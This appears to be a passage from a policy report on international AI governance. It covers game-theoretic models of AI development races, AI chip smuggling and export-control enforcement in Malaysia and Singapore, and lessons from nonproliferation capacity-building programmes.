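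Other researchers think the main danger is a race. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment while acknowledging that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or AGI) could fail catastrophically. If that is right, those most able to enforce safety rules are also the least willing to do so.

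*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level. A reckless team therefore does no harm if it loses. For example, a team with c = 0.2 and s = 0 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, which scores 0.4.

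Losing teams can still make the winner less safe. The model includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival winning and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the second team would drop every precaution to win, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.5.

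More competitors generally increase the risk of disaster. If μ and e are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If all capabilities are public, the chances rise to 67% and 83%. This suggests that inspections revealing who is ahead could increase the risk, although the model doesn't include the agreements that inspections might make possible.

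Sharing the prize helps in the same way as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner pledged half, and every team valued the donations as highly as its own profits, effective enmity would halve. The leader with a lead of 0.2 would double its safety level to 0.4.

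Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. With enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The same reasoning could apply to a government. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, the others should slow down too, so in this respect a race resembles a weakest-link good.

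### The race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants online, each playing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner got 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

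A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect 99 points, even with a 10% chance of a setback. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 7 points each. A player therefore gains from a small cut in safety as long as the rival doesn't respond, but both can end up far worse off if they keep responding to each other.

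From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with the 10% maximum and 56% of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In one of their analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

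That finding came from unplanned analyses, and it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The experiment also left out a central feature of AI risk, since a setback hurt only the winner. People might take more care if their choices could harm others, or they might race harder because losing would no longer keep them safe.

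A government that cuts back can gain at the other's expense, unlike a player in Van Huyck's number game. Each government would therefore still be tempted to cheat after a summit that had reassured both.

Researchers who see AI development as a race can object that help for small states goes to the wrong countries. If the state with the 30% risk is the United States or China, perfect enforcement by the other four still leaves a 30% chance of a breach. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues give this view some support in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022). In their simulations, unsafe development was less common when a few players had far more connections than the rest, and they suggest that regulators could influence everyone by acting on those few. However, their simulated players copy successful neighbours, which rival governments may not do.

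The best reply from the public-good side is that the group of leaders will not stay small. If the United States and China agreed to stop training beyond some level, developers elsewhere could catch up as the compute needed fell, and expecting this would give both governments a reason not to stop. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers may form a "privileged group", one that gains enough from a public good to provide it even if others contribute nothing. These powers could then provide much of the world's AI safety out of self-interest, although acting without coordination might intensify the race.

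The race view identifies the more urgent problem for a limit on training at today's frontier, because very few states could host a breach and the two most important are rivals. Smaller states already matter for chip controls and for the security of any weights they host. They will also matter for training limits once their data centres can reach the threshold. A government that waits until then to start recruiting inspectors will probably be too late.

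## AI chip controls in Malaysia and Singapore: what happens when one state enforces less

The United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China since 2022. American penalties for breaking the rule are severe, but the record of Malaysia and Singapore, which trade heavily with both countries, shows how much it can weaken when governments along the chips' route have fewer means or less reason to enforce it.

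### From the first controls to Malaysia's permits

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that these restrictions increased the incentive for diversion, the movement of a controlled good from its permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips to China from April 2025 until July, when the United States lifted the H20 restriction.

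The server trade through Southeast Asia was growing fast. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Much of this growth may have been legitimate. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and buyers had reason to hurry because the Biden administration had announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it.

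In February 2025, Singapore police arrested three men over sales of servers with Nvidia chips that later went to Malaysia, according to the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. Prosecutors charged them with fraud because breaking a US export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said the following month that the US government had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. He set up a task force to tighten the rules.

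In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to send high-performance AI chips of US origin out of or through the country, under its 2010 strategic trade law. It also looked into reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI, and found no evidence of illicit chip trade.

### The airport seizures

On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about $13 million (S$16.7 million), in the free trade zone. The servers were bound for another Asian country, and sending them there would have required a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, officers at the same airport seized another 30 servers, worth $12.2 million. They believed the shipment was linked to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts,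 including the one in June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs did not name the destination in either case.

Malaysian officers can evidently recognise an AI server when they open the crate. But smugglers do not apply for permits, so the permit requirement stops them only when officers inspect their shipments. If each server held eight chips, the usual number, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers got 280,000 chips into China in 2025.

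### Megaspeed and the 917 servers

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, by November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's record of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so have not been publicly located and could be in China, in storage, or at sites missing from Nvidia's record. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

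Two reports in late 2026 added to the suspicion. According to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. If the story is correct, restricted chips had entered China, though not necessarily from Megaspeed.

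Reuters then examined internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. A Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears in them often, and its agreements include computing capacity through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Contracts for capacity are not evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could generally rent computing power abroad legally at the time if they were not on a sanctions list and respected limits on its use.

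In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips, nine times as many as the two airport seizures combined. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

### Three governments with parts of the evidence

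Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025. On 12 November 2026, its authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) describes how Malaysia's position changed that week. On 10 November, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would cooperate but had still received no formal request from Singapore or the United States.

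On 19 November, sixteen months after the permit requirement began, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review of re-exports under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

American investigators may have had good reasons to share little, such as protecting a criminal case. But if Malaysia acts only on formal requests, it does nothing when nobody sends one. Waiting for a request also suits a government that does not want to investigate. In the weakest-link model, each state chooses its own effort, but here the efforts of Malaysia and Singapore depended partly on what the United States was willing to tell them.

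### The US rule on remote access

The United States responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

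The licence requirement for data centres that supply companies from China or certain other countries applies worldwide, provided the exporter knows about the arrangement. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for a "significant" amount of computing power at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that US export rules use for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is low enough to matter for a training limit, since that many H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the draft treaties, in about 38 days.

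Data centres that already supply this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it may cut supplies to those that tolerate evasion.

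In response, Nvidia quickly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026). Even before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled.

### Gaps in law and staff

Malaysia requires a permit for AI chips leaving the country but no licence to import them, and it does not make data centres disclose their end users. Without a licensing record of who received which chips, officials have little to compare with what they find in a data centre two years later.

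The gaps in Malaysian law may be partly a choice, though they look like a lack of capacity. Malaysia introduced its export permits about four months after the American request became public, so it could presumably have required import licences too.

The United States is short of enforcement capacity too. With the host government's cooperation, BIS can conduct an end-use check, sending an officer to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In the early 2020s, it made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these checks a year worldwide, across all controlled goods, and one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Those numbers may have grown since, but *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) still contrasts the bureau's small budget with the sums in recent smuggling cases.

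More checks would help, but they show only what is in the building that day. Megaspeed says American officials inspected it, and Nvidia catalogued its servers, yet the 50,000 chips are still unexplained.

### What Malaysia would lose by enforcing

Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of the national total, compared with 0.4% in 2021. In the weakest-link model, Malaysia loses a lot of trade for each unit of enforcement and gains little from a rule meant mainly to preserve an American lead. Both lower its stand-alone level of enforcement.

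The Chinese share also suggests how much computing power renting could provide. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 700 megawatts could run half a million of them. The real number must be lower, because data centres also run websites, video and company databases. Still, half a million H100s is not far below Epoch AI's central estimate of the total computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

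Nvidia fills part of the gap in Malaysian law with its own rules. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. That limit is reasonable given Nvidia's interest in selling chips, but loose as a way to keep computing power from China. It also doesn't apply to data centres outside the partner programme.

Nvidia may also have vetted Megaspeed hastily. Free Malaysia Today reported that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation in 2023. However, AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces Megaspeed to a firm incorporated under another name in 2015, so Nvidia may have had a longer history to examine.

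The November rule has probably made Malaysia more willing to enforce. The data-centre boom gives Malaysia a reason to leave Chinese customers alone, but the boom cannot continue without American chips. One banker told Teoh that no lender will lend to a company once the United States starts to investigate it.

### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate of chip smuggling to China. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China during 2024, using evidence such as online listings together with press reports on how many sellers there were and how much each sold. Its search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers of whole servers had an average stock of about 1,200 chips, and sellers of single cards had about 400. These figures implied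 a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines two methods. On the export side, it adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and the press, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this total because some allegations are false and some chips never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected diversions. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. The export side gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the Chinese side gives 700,000. Blending them, with more weight on the export side, gives 660,000.

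| Estimate | Period | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

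Epoch AI's export-side estimate also relies heavily on two unproven cases, which make up 89% of its 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. Another 141,000 come from the indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch AI allows for the lack of proof by giving Megaspeed a range that starts at zero.

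The largest uncertainty is how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it. Its middle value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on Malaysia's role. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap is the basis for the $3 billion that Stewart cites. Chinese customs officers have no reason to hide such imports, because selling the chips is legal in China. But two countries' figures for the same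 trade often disagree for ordinary reasons, for instance when goods travel through a third port and the exporter records that port as the destination. The gap is therefore consistent with smuggling on this scale but doesn't prove it. The two airport seizures, worth about $25 million together, equal less than 1% of the gap.

### Did tighter rules move the trade elsewhere?

When one country tightens enforcement, violations may shift to another, which is called displacement. If a country blocks x chips and smugglers reroute a share d of them, the buyer's supply falls by (1 − d)x. If d is 0, supply falls by the full number of chips the country blocks, whatever other countries do. If d is 1, blocking one route doesn't reduce supply while another stays open, and chip controls become a weakest-link good.

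In one well-documented case, a Chinese AI company had rented a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Singapore tightened its controls, the data-centre company asked the client to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The client changed its registration but kept its computing in the same data centre.

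Evidence about the chips themselves is weaker. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Smugglers were therefore using several countries at once, which would make switching easy, but the shipments do not show that anyone switched because Malaysia introduced permits. The 2026 seizures suggest that at least one group kept using Kuala Lumpur's airport a year later. The Straits Times also published a report that Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending chips through Japan, a rich country with a well-established export-control system, so weak enforcement may not be the only factor in smugglers' choice of route.

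Displacement from buying chips to renting them may matter more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. Many in Washington saw a gap in the bureau's powers over cloud services, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to close it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Malaysia's permit requirement did not cover renting, because a rented chip does not cross the border.

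This evidence suggests that d is well above zero, but it is too thin to estimate d's value. A better test would compare server trade through Malaysia, Vietnam, India and Japan before and after July 2025, allowing for the data centres each was building. The November rule will allow another test. It covers five countries at once and can extend to more, so a sudden rise in server imports in a country it does not cover would suggest displacement.

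### How much a partial leak matters

Defenders can reply that the controls slow China down even though some chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggling increased China's computing capacity by about half, to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, but that was still only about 9% of the world's total. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls work partly like a tax.

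China cannot easily replace intercepted chips with domestic ones. Huawei will probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited by the Hudson Institute. Each shipment that customs officers stop therefore deprives the buyer of computing capacity, unless the buyer can rent the same capacity or buy it legally. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 have made legal purchases easier, which reduces the value of stopping smuggled shipments.

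This reply is largely right if the goal is to keep an American lead. Malaysia's weak enforcement reduced the benefit of the controls to the United States, but stricter enforcement in Singapore still had some value, contrary to the strict weakest-link model.

Less leakage could defeat a limit on dangerous training. Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are mostly Blackwells, so Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold in the draft treaties, in about nine months. One developer would need to control all the chips and keep them in one place or closely connected, but much of the smuggling trade involves far smaller quantities. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Hundreds of leaks that small might never add up to a forbidden training run, but a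 single leak as large as Megaspeed's unaccounted-for stock could be enough for one.

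## Capacity building: helping weak enforcers enforce

Some governments would stop more violations if they had the inspectors, laws and equipment, and other governments can supply all three. Kanbur and Sandler argue that rich countries gain most from development aid when it keeps the poorest countries from becoming the weakest links in problems that cross borders. Donors can therefore justify capacity building from self-interest alone, which is unusual for aid.

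### What cheaper enforcement does

In the three-state example, C gains 2 per unit of safety and stops at an effort of 2. Suppose A and B offer to pay two-thirds of C's enforcement costs. C's own cost of effort q falls from q²/2 to q²/6, so its marginal cost falls from q to q/3. C now chooses an effort of 6, where q/3 equals 2, and its net benefit rises from 2 to 6.

Enforcement at 6 still costs 18, of which C pays 6 and the donors pay 12. A and B gain 32 when the common level rises from 2 to 6, so the offer is worth making. A cash payment of 8 would be cheaper and would leave C no worse off, but C could take the cash and go back to 2, which it has no reason to do under the cost-sharing offer. Further aid to C would be wasted because B also stops at 6.

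C's original cost of q²/2 is the same as A's and B's. Its officers are already as good as theirs, so training them to the donors' standard would change nothing. The donors have to subsidise C instead. Training is enough only for the other state that stopped at 2, whose inspections are costly. Donors who cannot tell the two kinds of state apart could offer training first and see whether enforcement rises, though this takes time.

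A state's stand-alone level is b/c, its gain per unit of safety divided by its cost factor. Aid that cuts c by two-thirds triples that level, so 2 becomes 6 and 0.2 becomes 0.6. But a state that gains nothing from enforcing stays at zero however much aid lowers c. The same is true of a state that gains 2 from each unit of safety but loses 2 in trade for each unit of effort, because its net gain is zero.

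Pressure and aid can work together on such a state. If other governments impose a penalty of f for each unit by which it falls short of 6, its level becomes (b + f)/c. With b at zero and c at 1, it takes a penalty of 6 per unit to raise the level to 6. If aid cuts c to one third, the level stays at zero without a penalty, but a penalty of 2 per unit is enough to raise it to 6.

### Equipment or money

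*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares giving money with giving in kind, which for enforcement means scanners or seconded inspectors. A finance ministry can spend donated money on something else, but it can also cut its own spending on scanners when foreign ones arrive, so giving equipment may be less safe than a donor expects.

A version of the model in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) shows how a poor country can divert part of its aid from enforcement. Suppose a rich country has wealth of 70 and a poor one has 20, and each is willing to spend up to half its wealth on enforcement. The poor country spends 10. If the rich country gives it 10 in money, it has 30 and spends 15. If the rich country instead gives it scanners worth 10, the poor country cuts its own spending from 10 to 5, and the total is again 15.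 In both cases, enforcement rises by only 5, so half the aid pays for something else.

Lei and her co-authors tested this prediction with 140 students in New Zealand, who played 30 rounds in pairs, one as a rich country and the other as a poor one. Aid in kind produced more of the public good when the rich player started with 8.25 of the pair's 10 units, but money produced more when the rich player started with 6.25. Given a choice, rich players preferred to give in kind in both situations, even though it was not always in their interest.

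Each version of the experiment had only 10 to 18 pairs. Every player wanted the public good, so the results concern capacity more than willingness. They suggest sending equipment and people to very poor states. This advice is of limited use for the chip trade, because Malaysia is a middle-income country and Singapore is richer per head than most donors.

### The Khan network in Malaysia

Malaysia had a similar problem with nuclear technology two decades before the AI chips. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist central to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, sold the programme's technology abroad through a loose network of businessmen. In 1997 Libya asked him for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Khan's chief organiser was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran a family company in Dubai and had married a Malaysian.

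The fullest official account comes from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). In 2001 Tahir brought what looked like an oil and gas contract to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had a factory with about 30 staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. He also sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner. Tinner took back the drawings as staff finished each part, and he erased the copies on the factory's computer. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore and made 14 types of component. It sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

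On 4 October 2003, authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya, and seized five containers. The containers held thousands of aluminium parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. Five weeks later, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 visited the head of Malaysia's Special Branch and told him about the network.

Malaysia lacked the capacity to enforce. The aluminium was not controlled, so nobody needed permission to buy it. Police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear specialists, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge because many other industries use similar ones. Officials repeatedly said that Tahir had apparently broken no regulations, according to Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested*. They eventually held him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial.

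The government may also have been unwilling to enforce. Dawn describes SCOPE as owned by a son of the prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi. The police accepted the company's explanation that Tahir had misled it. That may well be true, but the main evidence for it is an investigation by a government with an obvious interest in the outcome.

Better Malaysian enforcement might not have stopped the order. The police account names middlemen from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain, whose governments had not noticed the trade either. Salisbury (2018) argues in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks* that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections often matter as much as lax rules. SCOPE could machine precision parts, and Tahir had family in Malaysia. Salisbury also cites a count of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement, of which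 five involved Malaysia and six involved the United States.

In 2002, Malaysia most needed a warning. Its specialists said they could not have judged the parts without knowing about the secret network. Training cannot provide that kind of knowledge, and Malaysia and Singapore were still waiting for American evidence when they looked into Megaspeed in 2026.

### Resolution 1540 and Malaysia's export law

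The United Nations Security Council responded to such networks by passing Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to adopt domestic controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means to deliver them, away from non-state actors. A Council committee follows progress and matches states that ask for help with states that offer it.

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act six years after the resolution. The Act was published in the government gazette on 10 June 2010 and took effect on 1 April 2011, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, which describes it as the second export-control law in ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional bloc. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, gives the resolution as the reason for the Act, but the first benefit it lists is a better image among foreign investors, so Malaysia also had a commercial motive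 for regulating exports from the start.

NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that Malaysian ports became more popular with traffickers after changes at the port of Dubai, which Iranian and Pakistani networks had previously preferred. The United Arab Emirates had adopted an export-control law in 2007, so this may be an early case of tighter controls in one country displacing trafficking to another.

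Malaysia belongs to none of the four groups of supplier states that coordinate export controls, but it bases its list of controlled goods on the European Union's, according to BIS's *Malaysia Export Control Information*. Section 12 of the Act also covers unlisted goods when someone knows or reasonably believes that they may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule could have covered SCOPE's aluminium parts if anyone had suspected how they would be used.

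The same section is the legal basis for the AI chip permits of July 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains. The ministry could introduce the permits by directive because it already had the power to do so. A clause about weapons of mass destruction is an awkward basis for regulating goods that mostly run commercial software, but drafting a new law would have taken much longer.

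The Act had a mixed record against smugglers before the chip cases. Malaysia says it intercepted a North Korean arms shipment in 2011. But United Nations investigators reported in 2017 that North Korean intelligence was running an arms business from Malaysia, years after the Act took effect. Salisbury cites press reports for both. When MITI reviewed the Act in 2025, it was still looking for "technical gaps" in its own enforcement.

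Of the 193 UN members, 185 have sent the 1540 Committee a first report on their measures, and 157 have named an official contact, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). A first report lists what a government has done so far, which may be very little, and neither figure measures how many shipments were stopped. The committee said in November 2025 that states had made significant progress since the resolution, but that full implementation "remains a long-term task".

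The committee has few means to speed this up. Three of its nine expert posts were vacant in March 2026, and a training course for official contacts in Latin America in December 2025 was the first there since 2016. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom to work with governments, while Russia insists that the committee direct them strictly. According to UNODA's disarmament newsletter, *1540er* (2026), the committee published its first technical guide to national export controls only in its latest reporting year, more than 21 years after the resolution was adopted.

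### Destroyed missiles, unused monitors and chemical laws

The best results came from Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme that paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. It began in 1991, when Congress, at the urging of Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on this work. The programme cost roughly that much a year over the next two decades. It helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus remove the nuclear weapons they had inherited, and across the former Soviet Union it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles.

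Even the Nunn-Lugar programme wasted some of its money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Russia to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. The programme also depended on Russia wanting the help. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it could pay for the work itself and had grown tired of giving Americans access to its military sites.

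Chip controls have more in common with the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme, or EXBS. Since the late 1990s, it has helped dozens of countries draft export laws, train customs officers and buy detection equipment, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. In 2002, Congress's auditors found that American aid against nuclear smuggling was poorly coordinated and that nobody was using some of the equipment. In Lithuania, a radiation monitor had spent about two years in the basement of the US embassy while officials disagreed over whether it needed a new power line.

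EXBS can count the officers it has trained much more easily than the smugglers they have deterred. An increase in seizures might mean that officers have improved or that smuggling has increased. Cooperative Threat Reduction looks so much more successful partly because destroyed missiles are a clearer measure of progress.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to make its bans part of their criminal law. By 2003, only about a third had laws that covered all the main obligations. The members then adopted an action plan, and the treaty's secretariat offered model laws and legal advice. Nearly two decades later, the share was about 60%, although almost every government had joined and few had any commercial reason to resist.

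A complete law does not guarantee that officials will notice a violation in time. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies shipped chemicals to Syria without the licences that European law required. The chemicals included isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Belgium had a capable customs service, but the chemicals still left the country. The law did make it possible to prosecute the companies, and a court convicted them in 2019.

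### What exists for AI

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes test advanced models and develop shared testing methods, which builds capacity for verification. Most of them cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in their tests. Nearly all the founders are rich, with Kenya the main exception, so the network mostly connects governments that already had some expertise. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

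United Nations plans cover many more countries but have a different purpose. The General Assembly adopted a China-initiated resolution on AI capacity building in July 2024, and in 2025 the Secretary-General proposed a voluntary global fund of $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would pay for computing power, data and skills so that poorer countries can use AI and build their own. That is a reasonable aim, but enforcement requires other skills, such as inspecting data centres, which engineers do not learn by running them.

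Aid that pays for chips could even increase the number of states that have to enforce a training limit. An H100 cost around $30,000 new, so the 1,000 needed to reach the lowest threshold in the draft treaties within a month cost about $30 million, excluding buildings and power. Donors could ask for a register of large users and a right of inspection when they pay for the chips, which would be far easier than adding either later.

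EXBS and similar programmes already teach customs officers to identify controlled goods. AI servers are much easier to identify than centrifuge parts because they are expensive and usually have a model number. Malaysian officers can already recognise them, so to enforce chip controls they need import records, analysts to check those records and tips about which crates to open more than they need further identification workshops.

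### Laws on paper

Critics of capacity building can point out that a government that profits from lax enforcement will accept the training, pass the law and then not enforce it. The model supports them, because in it aid multiplies a state's existing willingness to enforce but does not create it. The money at stake is also far larger than the aid. EXBS has some tens of millions of dollars a year for dozens of countries, while Malaysia approved more than $20 billion of data-centre investment in six months.

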